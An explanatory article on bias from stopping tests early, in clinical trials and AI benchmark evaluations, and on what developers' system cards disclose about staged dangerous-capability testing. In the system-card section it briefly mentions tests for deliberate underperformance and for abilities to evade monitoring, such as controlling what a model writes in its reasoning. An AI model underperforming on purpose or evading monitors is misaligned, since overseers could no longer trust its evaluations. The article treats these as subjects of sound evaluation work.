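A trial of mistletoe extract for advanced pancreatic cancer is one of the few with a published adjusted estimate. As PANDA recounts, the investigators planned for 428 patients, with interim looks after 220 and 320 patients and an O'Brien-Fleming-type stopping boundary. At the first look, median survival was 4.8 months with the extract and 2.7 without it, and the monitoring committee recommended stopping. The investigators used the stagewise ordering to calculate the *hazard ratio*, the death rate with the extract relative to the rate without it. It was 0.49, with an interval of 0.36 to 0.65.

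That is also the naive estimate, because the stagewise method never changes the estimate after a first-look stop. The investigators did not report the test statistic or the boundary, but the interval implies a standard error of 0.15 on the log scale. The result was therefore about 4.7 standard errors from no effect, while the boundary at half the planned information would be 2.96.

The COVID-19 trial of sabizabulin also stopped at its first look, but much closer to the boundary. Barnette and colleagues (2022) reported that the odds of survival among the first 150 patients were 3.23 times as high with the drug as with placebo, with an interval of 1.45 to 7.22 and a p-value of 0.0042. The p-value was below the stopping threshold of 0.016 but above the threshold of 0.003 that applied before the late cut in the planned sample size, so the trial would have continued under the original plan.

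Applying the corrections to both trials gives approximately:

| Estimate | Mistletoe: hazard ratio for death | Sabizabulin: odds ratio for survival |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.49 | 3.23 |
| Stagewise (median-unbiased) | 0.49 | 3.23 |
| Bias-adjusted (Whitehead) | 0.49 | 3.09 |
| Conditional | 0.50 | 1.51 |

The choice of method hardly matters for the mistletoe trial, because its result was so far past the boundary. For sabizabulin, the conditional method removes almost two thirds of the effect on the logarithmic scale, giving an estimate of 1.51 with an exact interval from about 0.1 to 6.7. That method overcorrects near a boundary, so 1.51 is not a best guess. However, the estimates vary enough between methods to show that the data from 150 patients left the size of the effect very uncertain.

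When the trial stopped, it had already enrolled more patients than the interim analysis covered. With all 204 patients, the odds ratio was 2.77, with an interval of 1.37 to 5.58. Subtracting the interim result gives a rough odds ratio of 1.7 for the later patients alone, with an interval of about 0.4 to 7. This is lower than the interim estimate, as one would expect if that estimate was high partly by luck, but there were far too few later patients to tell whether it was. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also raised other doubts, including about the high death rate on placebo and differences in standard care between the two groups. It declined to authorise the drug in 2023.

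The mistletoe result was not replicated either, although stopping early had barely changed the estimate. Kathrin Wode and colleagues (2024) gave 290 patients with advanced pancreatic cancer either mistletoe or a placebo and found a hazard ratio of 1.13 (interval 0.89 to 1.44). The earlier trial had no placebo, and its control patients lived for a median of 2.7 months, when the investigators had planned for five. The patients and their other treatment also differed between the two trials, and correcting for early stopping does not address any of these problems.

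### What the reporting rules require

Most medical journals ask authors to follow CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised trials. The current version requires authors to describe any interim analyses and stopping guidelines. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* adds that they should give the reason for an early stop and say who made the decision, including what part the funder played. The checklist does not require an estimate adjusted for early stopping.

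Munya Dimairo and colleagues published an extension of CONSORT for adaptive designs in 2020. An *adaptive design* lets investigators change a trial in planned ways as data come in, and group sequential designs are the most common kind. The extension requires authors to report the decision criteria they set beforehand, whether these were binding, the interim results, and the decisions that followed. Authors must also state which statistical methods they used to estimate the effect, but they may use a naive method.

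The FDA goes further in its 2019 guidance on adaptive designs, which tells companies to plan adjusted estimates in advance and use them where suitable methods exist. Where no such methods exist, companies should assess the likely bias and present the estimates with appropriate caution.

A successor is on its way from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and industry agree on common guidelines. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is the American publication of the draft, which ICH endorsed for consultation on 25 June 2025. It sets out an expectation of "limited to no bias" in the primary estimate, even at some cost in variance. After the trial, the company should submit:

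- the original plan, including the anticipated stopping rule
- the actual number and timing of the interim looks, with their results
- the decisions made, and the reasons for any departure from the plan
- estimates, intervals and p-values adjusted for the design

If patients' results keep arriving after the decision to stop, the company should report both the interim analysis and the analysis of all the data, as the sabizabulin investigators did.

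For futility, the draft instead recommends *nonbinding* rules, because the decision to stop often depends on safety data and other evidence besides the main outcome. Investigators may override these rules without raising the false positive rate, but this flexibility makes the estimate harder to correct. Calculating the truncated distribution requires knowing which results would have led to a stop.

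E20 was still a draft in mid-2026. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* lists only an annex on good clinical practice as a final guideline from the June assembly. ICH met again in Prague on 17 and 18 November, and GMP Publishing's notice of that meeting mentions the adoption of a guideline on stability testing but not E20. Drug companies have complained that the draft requires more justification for an adaptive design than for a conventional one, according to *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026).

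| Rules | Stopping rule | Stopping stage | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT 2025 | yes | yes, with the reason for stopping | no |
| CONSORT adaptive extension (2020) | yes, and whether binding | yes, with interim results | only the method used |
| FDA guidance (2019) | yes | yes | yes, where methods exist |
| ICH E20 (draft) | yes | yes, with interim results | yes |

The two CONSORT documents apply to journal articles, while the FDA and ICH documents cover what companies submit to regulators. FDA guidance is not legally binding.

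None of the four prescribes a particular correction. The mistletoe investigators used a recognised adjustment that could not have changed their estimate. For a trial that stops at its first look, the stopping rule and the interim result are therefore more useful to a reader than the adjusted figure. The sabizabulin corrections above required only the interim estimate, its standard error, the threshold for stopping and the share of the planned data collected by then.

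## Experiments: AI benchmarks stopped early

When a drug trial stops early, nobody learns what the remaining patients would have shown. But AI testers can run a benchmark to the end, work out where a stopping rule would have ended it, and compare the score at that point with the final one. In 2026 several research groups published *replays* of this kind, mostly to show how much computing early stopping saves.

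### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built optstop for benchmarks in which a model attempts every item several times. As results come in, the tool computes a credible interval for the model's average score and ends the test once the interval is narrower than a chosen width. A fallback rule fits a line to the most recent widths and ends the test if the slope is close to zero, which indicates that the interval has stopped shrinking. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a short introduction to the tool, suggests trying it on finished evaluations first, then in a "shadow mode" that only records where it would have stopped, and letting it end tests only after that.

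Pilditch tested optstop in shadow mode in nine settings, each with about 200 items and 10 attempts per item. The target was a 97% credible interval less than 5 percentage points wide. Three settings used pass/fail scoring, with two older OpenAI models answering mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions at success rates of about 5%, 50% and 83%. The other six used a writing benchmark that scores answers from 0 to 10, and he varied performance by limiting the length of the answers. The tool treated these scores as ordered categories in three settings and as continuous numbers in the other three.

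The table gives the share of attempts saved and the difference between the full and stopped scores, in percentage points of the scale, with a 94% interval. Pilditch counted a setting as equivalent if the whole interval lay within 2 points of zero, or within 1 point for the categories.

| Setting | Attempts saved | Full score minus stopped score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, low | 84% | +0.6 (−1.0 to +2.5) | undecided |
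| Pass/fail, middle | 59% | −1.1 (−2.9 to +0.7) | undecided |
| Pass/fail, high | 77% | +0.5 (−0.3 to +1.2) | equivalent |
| Categories, low | 75% | 0.0 (−0.2 to +0.2) | equivalent |
| Categories, middle | 57% | +0.1 (−0.2 to +0.3) | equivalent |
| Categories, high | 92% | −0.6 (−1.1 to 0.0) | undecided |
| Continuous, low | 97% | +0.1 (−0.2 to +0.5) | equivalent |
| Continuous, middle | 93% | 0.0 (−0.4 to +0.5) | equivalent |
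| Continuous, high | 95% | +0.3 (−0.2 to +0.9) | equivalent |

Pilditch attributes the two undecided pass/fail results to how little information a single pass or fail gives. He attributes the third result to a mismatch between the tool, which tracks the most common score when scores are categories, and the comparison, which uses the average. The gap in the third result is just under two standard errors, so it could also be chance.

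He then pooled all nine settings and found an average difference of +0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 97% interval of −0.002 to +0.003. He thinks this resolves the three undecided cases, but it is weak evidence about pass/fail tests because pooling gives the most weight to the least noisy settings. Judging by the published intervals, the three pass/fail settings together get only about 5% of the weight. In the low pass/fail setting, where the full score is about 5%, the data are still consistent with a stopped score 2.5 points lower.

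The pooled figure also compares the two runs item by item, only on items both reached, so it leaves out error from which items the stopped run happened to include. In the high continuous setting, the stopped run had reached 100 of the 200 items. Its score differs by 0.3 points from the full run's score on those 100 items and by 2.2 points from the full run's score on all 200, so most of the 2.2-point gap comes from which items were included.

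### An interval for these items or for all such items

In a separate simulation, Pilditch generated pass/fail data with a known average success rate, using 20, 50 or 100 items and 10 attempts per item. A 94% credible interval contained the true average in only about 80% of the simulated data sets. Early stopping could not have caused this shortfall, because the simulation used fixed sample sizes.

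Pilditch blames finite samples and an indirect target, and the design of the simulation makes it possible to be more exact. The tool's interval describes the average success rate on the items tested. The simulation compared it with the average over the whole population from which the items came. With 10 attempts per item and the amount of variation between items that he chose, the error from having a limited number of items has the same variance as the error from having a limited number of attempts. The interval covers only the second error, so it is too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt 2$. A 94% interval extends 1.88 standard errors to either side, and its coverage falls to

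$$2\,\Phi(1.88/\sqrt 2) - 1 = 82\%$$

which is close to what he found. Miller's clustered standard errors address the same problem in tests with a fixed sample size. A stopping rule makes it worse in one respect: the interval can reach its target width through repeated attempts at a few items, even though the score would change noticeably with other items.

### Why stopping on precision distorts the score less

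A rule that stops on a favourable result selects lucky runs, which is where the bias in the earlier sections comes from. A precision rule looks at the width of the interval instead. For normally distributed scores with a known spread, the width depends only on the number of observations, so the rule always stops at the same sample size and there is nothing to correct. If the testers have to estimate the spread, the stopping time becomes random, but for normal data the sample mean is independent of the sample standard deviation. The estimate therefore keeps its ordinary distribution around the true value at whatever point the test stops. (Coverage can still suffer slightly, because the rule tends to stop when the estimated spread is too small.)

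Pass/fail scores lack this protection. Their variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate, so the width of the interval depends on the rate that the testers want to estimate. Suppose they give a system 100 attempts, stop if the ordinary 95% interval is less than 10 points wide, and otherwise run 100 more. If the system rarely succeeds, the interval is narrow enough only when there are at most 6 successes, so the precision rule acts as a futility rule. If the true rate is 7%, 44% of tests stop after the first batch, with an average estimate of 4.7%. The estimates from the remaining tests average 7.9%, and the average over all tests is 6.5%.

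The distortion almost disappears when the success rate $p$ is near 50%, because $p(1-p)$ hardly changes there. It is greatest when successes are rare, and rare successes matter most in a test for dangerous abilities. Pilditch replayed each of his settings 15 times with the items in random order. For pass/fail scoring, the largest bias caused by which attempts came before the stop was 1.2 points, in the setting with a success rate of about 5%. He judges this small next to the target width of 5 points, but it is about a quarter of the score.

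optstop has a safeguard for very low scores. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so the interval has to be less than 1 point wide instead of 5. The fallback rule becomes five times stricter as well. Pilditch tried this on simulated data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, the test stopped after 120 attempts and gave an estimate of 2.7%, which was too high because the prior pulls estimates towards 50%. With it, the test continued to 910 attempts and gave 0.8%.

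In that experiment, though, he had set the safeguard to start below 10% instead of the default 1%. If the tool compares its own estimate with the trigger, an estimate of 2.7% after 120 attempts would not have activated the safeguard at the default, and the test would have stopped there. The safeguard was also inactive in all nine settings of the main test, where the lowest success rate was about 5%. An evaluator who cares about abilities that appear in 2% or 3% of attempts would have to raise the trigger.

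The fallback rule has had even less testing. None of the nine settings would have triggered it at the default values, and Pilditch tested it on simulated data with a slope threshold 100 times looser than the default.

Pilditch appeals to the likelihood principle to argue that stopping at will is statistically valid. He acknowledges that the principle does not strictly cover the tool's decisions about single items, which use a prior that depends on the data.

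### Pocock's boundaries on a leaderboard

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied group sequential designs to AI benchmarks. They replayed recorded answers from 206 vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on six datasets totaling about 14,400 questions. Each replay began with 600 questions and added more in batches. At each look, they computed a repeated confidence interval with Pocock's multiplier.

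An average model needed about 15% of the questions for an interval of ±3 points, 20% for ±2.5, 30% for ±2 and half for ±1.5. Going from 8,000 questions to all 14,400 narrowed the interval's full width only from 2.9 points to 2.7, because the overall score gives each dataset equal weight and most of the uncertainty comes from the small, noisy ones.

The savings were smaller for comparisons. Arviv and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs from the 50 best models and stopped each comparison when the difference became significant. Stopping early usually saved at least 60% of the questions when the two models differed by more than 2 points. When they were less than 1.2 points apart, the comparison typically used all the questions without finding a significant difference. The sequential method separated 76% of the pairs, against 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions, but it could use up to twelve times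 as many questions on a close pair.

Arviv and colleagues report interval widths, significant differences and savings, but they do not check for bias by comparing a model's score at the stop with its score on the full benchmark. This omission may be minor for a rule that stops on precision. But one of their examples also stops testing any model that falls below 60 points, which removed 86 of the 206 models and cut the total cost to 30%. According to the paper, samples of 1,000 questions or fewer often leave an uncertainty of more than ±5.5 points. If the rule drops a model only when its whole interval lies below 60, a model dropped with that much uncertainty has scored below 54.5, even if its true score is 58. Dropping it may be the right decision, but its score is likely to be too low.

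They also did not adjust for the number of pairs. With 1,000 comparisons at the 5% level, some of the significant differences could be false positives, and the replays do not measure how many are.

### Intervals that hold at every sample size

Pocock's method requires a schedule of looks, but many testers simply watch the results as they arrive. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated the effect of this on a leaderboard of six equally good models. When the ranking was checked 200 times, an ordinary 5% procedure wrongly declared at least one model better than another in 30% or 51% of runs, depending on the test. With a single planned look, the rate was below 4%.

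A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that has a 95% chance of containing the true value at all sample sizes at once. Testers can look after every attempt and stop whenever they like. The simplest construction, which *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses for research on the inner workings of neural networks, divides the allowed error of $\alpha = 0.05$ among all possible sample sizes. Sample size $n$ gets the share

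$$\alpha_n = \frac{6\alpha}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

and these shares add up to $\alpha$ because the sum of $1/n^2$ over all whole numbers is $\pi^2/6$. The interval then extends

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha_n)}{2n}}$$

to either side of the observed average. For 100 attempts, that is 25.9 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful.

Betting gives narrower intervals. To test whether a system's success rate could be $m$, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on every attempt at odds that would be fair if the rate were $m$. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the gambler puts the chance of another success at $q = (s+1)/(s+f+2)$. A success multiplies the gambler's money by $q/m$, and a failure multiplies it by $(1-q)/(1-m)$. If the true rate is $m$, the average multiplier is

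$$m\cdot\frac{q}{m} + (1-m)\cdot\frac{1-q}{1-m} = 1$$

so the gambler cannot expect to gain. As with the Bayes factors discussed earlier, this leaves at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The confidence sequence therefore consists of all values of $m$ against which the gambler has less than 20 units. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the gambler has

$$W(m) = \frac{s!\,f!}{(s+f+1)!}\cdot\frac{1}{m^s(1-m)^f}$$

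This is also the Bayes factor against $m$ for someone who considers all success rates equally likely beforehand.

Take the robot test again, with 61 successes in 100 attempts that we treat as independent. The ordinary interval ran from 51.4% to 70.6% and excluded 50%. Against a rate of 50%, the gambler ends up with only 1.4 units, far short of 20. The betting interval runs from 45.1% to 75.5%, about 1.6 times as wide as the ordinary one. The table gives the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval, in percentage points, if the system keeps succeeding 61% of the time. (The betting interval is slightly lopsided, so the table gives half its width.)

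| Attempts | Ordinary interval | Betting | Error shared among sample sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.6 | 15.2 | 25.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.4 |

The betting interval needs roughly 290 attempts to become as narrow as the ordinary interval is after 100. Testers who would have stopped long before the planned end may still be better off with the betting interval.

A confidence sequence, like the repeated intervals, does not remove the bias from stopping on a good result. If the testers stop as soon as the betting interval lies above 50%, a test that ends after 20 attempts has at least 17 successes, so the observed success rate is at least 85%.

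### Choosing questions as well as the stopping time

A benchmark has a limited number of questions, so testers can also try to reach a narrow interval sooner by asking the most informative ones. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) built confidence sequences that use earlier models' results to predict which questions a new model will get right. They tested several ways of choosing the next question on simulated benchmarks of 500 questions, stopping when the interval reached a target width. No method was best in every case, but picking questions at random, combined with a simple form of betting, was competitive for all five kinds of simulated model. When the new model differed strongly from the earlier models, the predictions were poor and the tests took longer.

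Hsu and Shekhar's evidence on coverage is thin. When they gave the procedure the true success probability for each question, coverage over 50 runs was consistent with 95%. The more realistic comparison used only 16 runs for each kind of model, and a procedure with only 90% coverage would have no misses in 16 runs about 19% of the time. They also warn that the version they implemented, which checks a few hundred candidate values instead of all of them, is a heuristic and not valid in general.

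*CELEUS* (2026) describes another method that chooses its questions. In its experiments, the method reached the target precision with 54% to 62% fewer questions than the alternatives. It also keeps apart the two errors that optstop's interval mixes up. One part of the interval covers the questions in the benchmark that the model has not yet answered, and it shrinks as testing continues. The other covers the difference between this benchmark and the wider population of such questions, and depends only on the size of the benchmark. For $N$ questions and an error allowance of 2.5%, the second part is

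$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 80}{2N}}$$

or 6.6 points for 500 questions and 10.5 points for 200. This is a cautious bound that assumes nothing about the scores except that they lie between 0 and 1. Even so, it puts the 5-point target for optstop's 200-item tests in perspective: no number of repeated attempts can reduce this part.

Khosravi and Huo applied their method to recorded results from 395 language models. They needed only 6.2% of the full evaluation to identify the top three models on the MMLU benchmark, because most models were far from the top. After half of the benchmark, they could order only 50% of the pairs among the twenty best models, and after half of another benchmark, WinoGrande, only 2%. One of 900 replays produced a false statement, well below the 5% that the method allows.

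### What a replay can measure

All these studies treat the full run's result as the correct answer. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on cheaper benchmarks, defines the field's goal as reproducing the full evaluation's result at lower cost. That goal is sensible for anyone who would otherwise pay for the full run. But if the full run underestimates a model, because the prompts were poor or the model had too little time, a method that reproduces its result exactly will underestimate the model too. The stopped run is also part of the full run, so chance results in the early attempts affect both. In the middle pass/fail setting of Pilditch's test, 41% of the attempts in the reference score came from the stopped run.

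*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses confidence sequences to decide whether an edited version of a program beats the current one without running both on every task. Its guarantee applies to the table of scores that a full run would have produced, so it does not cover any change in the program's scores if it were run a second time.

Within this limit, a researcher can replay a benchmark many times with the questions in shuffled order and measure the whole distribution of the stopped score around the full score, separately for runs that stopped early and runs that continued. The published replays mostly don't report this. Arviv and colleagues replayed each of their 206 models in ten random orders, which would be enough for a rough table of conditional bias like the ones for simulated trials.

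A replay cannot show what happens when the person who stops the test cares about the result. Pilditch set the target width before the main test and applied the same one everywhere. In a smaller test on three benchmarks, changing the target from 5 points to 20 cut the number of attempts from 608 to 117, out of 1,500 planned. A developer who chooses the width after watching the score can therefore choose when to stop and still describe the rule as based on precision. A record made at the time would help outsiders check for this. optstop logs each stopping decision with its reason. The stopping method in *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026), made for poker-playing AI agents, is designed to let a third party recheck the verdict at the point where the test ended.

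A replay also needs results from after the stopping point. These studies had them because all the answers had already been collected. When a developer skips an expensive second stage because the first one looked reassuring, there is no full run to compare with.

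## Published documents: how developers stage their evaluations and what they disclose

If no full run of a test exists, readers need figures from the developer to correct for the early stop. Two kinds of published document could contain them. A *safety framework* sets out which dangerous abilities a company tests for and how it responds to the results. A *system card* (some companies call it a model card or safety report) is released with a particular model and describes the tests run on it.

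### From cheap tests to expensive ones

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, argues that more frequent model releases require evaluations that can keep up. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a growing suite of automated tests for these releases, alongside slower "deep dives" by experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Whether testing continues therefore depends partly on judgement, whereas in a group sequential design it depends on whether the results cross a boundary.

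Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes its sequence of evaluations in more detail. Google normally gives a new frontier model a full assessment before its first release outside the company. For later versions, it begins with a less demanding check of features such as the model's size, origin and general benchmark scores, and may add light versions of its dangerous-capability tests. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version is meaningfully more capable and the increase could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. The full assessment compares the model with an *alert threshold*, which Google sets somewhat below the *critical capability level* at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm. If a model crosses the alert threshold, Google analyzes it more closely, with outside experts if needed.

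Google compares each later version with the last one that had a full assessment, rather than with the version just before it. This is a sensible precaution when versions follow each other quickly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash dated between 19 May and 2 September 2026. If each version were 4 points better than the one before and a gain of 5 points triggered a full assessment, comparisons between consecutive versions would never trigger one, even though the last version would be 12 points better than the first.

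The comparison is also noisy. With 300 questions and success rates near 50%, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 4 points. A version that is really 5 points better would score no better about 11% of the time, and the developer might skip the full assessment for that reason.

Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the results for Gemini 3 Pro, which reached no critical level, and notes that Flash is the less capable model. This reasoning works if Flash is also weaker at the dangerous tasks, but any underestimate of Pro's abilities then carries over to Flash.

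Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, a fourfold increase in "effective compute" since the last model assessed, or six months of accumulated improvements, triggered a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, instead makes an argument with numbered claims, for example that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Such an argument draws on many kinds of evidence and is not settled by any single score, so the mathematics of stopping boundaries applies only to the individual tests that feed into it.

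### What a system card contains

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is detailed enough to compare with a trial report. It gives the size of most test sets, describes how OpenAI scored them and often states a threshold. The table covers four of OpenAI's own tests and two by outside evaluators, the security company Irregular and AISI. "Not stated" means that the card's text doesn't give the information, which is not evidence that anyone stopped a test early.

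| Test | Planned size | Attempts run | Why testing ended | Interval | Result published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, on errors in laboratory protocols | 108 questions | not stated | not stated | not stated | score and threshold |
| Debugging of OpenAI's research experiments | 41 bugs | not stated | not stated | not stated | score and verdict |
| ExploitBench, on known browser-engine flaws | 41 flaws | 5 per flaw | not stated | not stated | score |
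| Expert-supervised attack on a browser | not stated | not stated | success, then success on the official release | not stated | narrative |
| Irregular's CyScenarioBench, on long cyberattacks | 10 challenges | not stated | not stated | not stated | average and number solved |
| AISI's test of mathematics without written reasoning | not stated | not stated | limited testing time | 95%, in a chart | estimate |

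OpenAI does give 95% intervals elsewhere in the card, for a test of deliberate underperformance, and states that the model answered 400 questions three times each. Reporting the same details for every dangerous-capability score would answer several of the questions in the table.

If a report doesn't give the number of attempts per question, a reader has to infer it from the score. Astra scored 41.36% on ProtocolQA, which has 108 questions. One attempt at each question could not produce that score, since 44 correct answers would give 40.74% and 45 would give 41.67%. Three attempts at each would fit, since 134 correct answers out of 324 is 41.36%. This method fails for TroubleshootingBench, another laboratory test, where Astra scored 48.44% on 156 questions. With right-or-wrong scoring, the smallest number of complete passes that fits is seven. Perhaps OpenAI ran the test seven times, gave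 partial credit, or left some attempts out of the average.

Whether Astra scored clearly below the ProtocolQA threshold of 54% depends on how many times it attempted each question. Astra refuses some biology questions, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts refusals as successes, which was 45.37%. With one attempt per question, the ordinary confidence interval for that score is 36% to 55%, which includes the threshold. With three attempts per question, the interval could be as narrow as 40% to 51%, if results from repeated attempts at the same question were no more alike than results from different questions.

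The threshold is uncertain too, because it is the 80th-percentile score among 19 scientists with doctorates. If those 19 are a random sample of such scientists, a 95% interval for the true 80th percentile runs from the eighth-best score in the group to the best.

On the debugging test, Astra scored 78.05%, which matches 32 of 41 bugs. The ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from 65% to 91%. OpenAI says the score is below its threshold for High capability in AI self-improvement, the second-highest of its risk levels. Its text doesn't give the threshold, so readers can't tell whether Astra missed it by a few bugs or by a wide margin.

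How an evaluation counts refusals and partial answers can matter more than sampling error. Astra answered 38 of 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge correctly and refused or only partly answered another 16. Its score was 63% if those 16 count as failures and 90% if they count as successes, with standard errors of about 6 and 4 points. The threshold was 80%, so the counting rule determines whether Astra exceeded it. OpenAI reports both figures and uses the higher one, which is the cautious choice in a test for dangerous capabilities.

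Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) organises its evidence around verdicts on capability levels. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it assesses both the critical level and a lower "tracked" level, and has separate sections on additional static tests, outside testing and deliberate underperformance. Another section uses its verdict as the heading: "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D." Such a verdict combines several kinds of evidence, so it has a sampling distribution only if the company also specifies how the evidence determines the verdict.

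### Deadlines and token limits

If testers fix a deadline in advance and report all the attempts they have made by then, the results do not affect when they stop. The deadline reduces precision but causes no bias, so the naive estimate and interval need no correction.

AISI's work on Astra comes closest to this case. The institute had limited testing time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps). It tested whether the model had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, such as controlling what it writes in its reasoning, but not whether it could evade monitors in practice. OpenAI reports this limitation and says that AISI declined to draw a conclusion about Astra's overall monitorability. A statistical correction to the completed tests could not replace the missing ones, because the two sets of tests measure different things.

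A deadline can still cause bias if it removes some kinds of attempts more often than others. Suppose a system succeeds at 80% of short tasks and 20% of long ones, and the testers start 50 attempts at each. By the deadline, all the short attempts have finished but only 20 of the long ones have. The finished attempts contain about 44 successes in 70, or 63%, although the system's success rate over both kinds of task is 50%. Testers should report the unfinished attempts as well, since omitting them biases the estimate.

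A *token limit* restricts how much text a model may produce in one attempt. It cuts the attempt short but leaves the number of attempts unchanged. Let $T$ be the number of tokens the model needs to succeed at a randomly chosen task, with $T$ infinite if it never would. A test with a limit of $B$ tokens estimates

$$p(B) = \Pr(T \le B)$$

This probability cannot fall as $B$ increases. The test gives an unbiased estimate of $p(B)$, and the naive interval is correct for that quantity. Reading the result as the success rate with a larger budget is a mistake, and running more attempts with the same budget would not correct it, because the interval would only narrow around $p(B)$.

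OpenAI reports the effect of token limits well in ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in which the model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It gives the success rate as a function of the tokens used, up to a maximum, so a reader can see whether the rate was still rising at the limit. AISI has found that fixed budgets understate what agents can do. In the browser test in the Astra card, for example, Astra found its first working attack after 29 hours, so a run stopped at 24 hours would have counted as a failure.

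### When the next stage measures something else

The later stages of an AI evaluation often use harder tasks, different tools or another version of the model. Each stage then has its own true value, so pooling the results would produce a number with no clear meaning.

A later stage is easier to interpret when it uses fresh attempts at new tasks. Suppose a developer gives a model 100 cheap questions and runs an expensive test on new tasks only if the model gets at least 50 right. Luck in the first stage affects whether the second takes place. But given the model's true ability at the new tasks, the second-stage results have the same distribution as if the developer had always planned to run that test. If the developer reports the second-stage score separately, it therefore needs no correction for the first stage.

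The first-stage score tends to understate the model's success rate when the evaluation ends there. If the true rate on the first-stage questions is 55%, the model falls short of 50 correct answers about 13% of the time, and the evaluation ends. Its average score in those cases is about 47%, so the published figure is on average 8 points too low. This is the same bias that truncating a distribution usually produces. Here, though, the developer never planned a later batch of the same tasks that could have corrected the estimate. To check a borderline result, it would have to repeat the first-stage test.

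Nor does a correction to the first-stage score predict the result of the second stage. The tests of Astra's cyber abilities illustrate the difficulty. Irregular tested the model without access to the public internet and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra failed all seven of the most difficult challenges in one of its suites, FrontierCyber. (With so few challenges, a system with a true success rate of 35% would also fail all seven about one time in twenty.)

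OpenAI's own experts then describe a different outcome in the same card. They gave Astra web access, the highest reasoning setting and up to 64 subordinate agents. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but did not supply ideas. Astra broke into an operating-system kernel within 12 hours. In the browser test, its attack succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts found that the build lacked some of its normal protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

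The card does not say that OpenAI ran these tests because of Irregular's results, so this may not have been a staged decision. But Irregular's tests alone would have been a poor basis for predicting what happened with more resources. OpenAI concluded that Astra reached Critical, OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity.

Continuing the browser test also shows how results can shape the next step without biasing the main claim, which was that the model *can* produce such an attack. One verified success is enough to establish that. Estimating how *often* the model succeeds would require the number of runs, including the failures, and the stopping rule.

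The version of the model matters as much as the task. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a pre-release checkpoint of Astra. The checkpoint scored 57.8% on SecureBio's test of practical virology, excluding questions it refused. OpenAI reported scores on its 322 virology questions from SecureBio of 55.8% with refusals counted as failures and 63.1% with refusals counted as successes, which implies about 60% with refusals excluded. The gap between 57.8% and 60% is less than one standard error, so it need not reflect a real difference between the versions. Comparing 57.8% with either of OpenAI's published figures would mix differences in scoring with differences in the model.

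Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of one model. Fable has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the successors released on 9 November are set up the same way. A low score for Fable on a biology test may therefore reflect its safeguards, while the same test on Mythos is a better measure of the model's knowledge. A staged evaluation that switched from one to the other would change what it measures partway through.

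OpenAI deals with a similar problem by also testing a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which it has trained to refuse less. On a test of predicting how mutations change a human protein, the ordinary version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, and OpenAI put the higher figure in its table. Choosing the maximum introduces a small upward bias. If two scores have the same true value and independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the larger one is too high by

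$$\sigma/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.56\,\sigma$$

on average. In a test for a dangerous ability this errs on the safe side, in contrast to the bias from stopping because a model seems weak. The threshold was 0.60, so the choice made no difference to the verdict.

### Did the results decide when testing ended?

Much of Astra's biological evaluation looks more like a fixed set of tests than a trial with interim looks. OpenAI used four tests for the High level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. Astra passed the threshold in three of them, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. OpenAI also used four tests for the Critical level, which covers helping experts develop dangerous new threats and completing work without human intervention. Astra reached none of those four thresholds. OpenAI also reported two older tests that it was about to retire.

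OpenAI published a score for each of these ten tests, including the unfavourable ones. If it planned to run them all regardless of the results, it did not stop early between tests, and the scores need no correction for that. Running more tests still raises the chance that at least one score crosses its threshold by luck, but this multiple-testing problem is separate from truncation.

The remaining stage, which is more expensive, consists of further studies of how much the model helps people in a real laboratory. OpenAI says the results may change the High verdict. The company acted on a positive result from cheaper tests without waiting for these studies. The scores that triggered the decision may be too high, in which case OpenAI has applied safeguards it did not need. A company that skips the expensive test after a low score leaves its model with fewer safeguards, so it has more reason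 to guard against a score that is low by chance.

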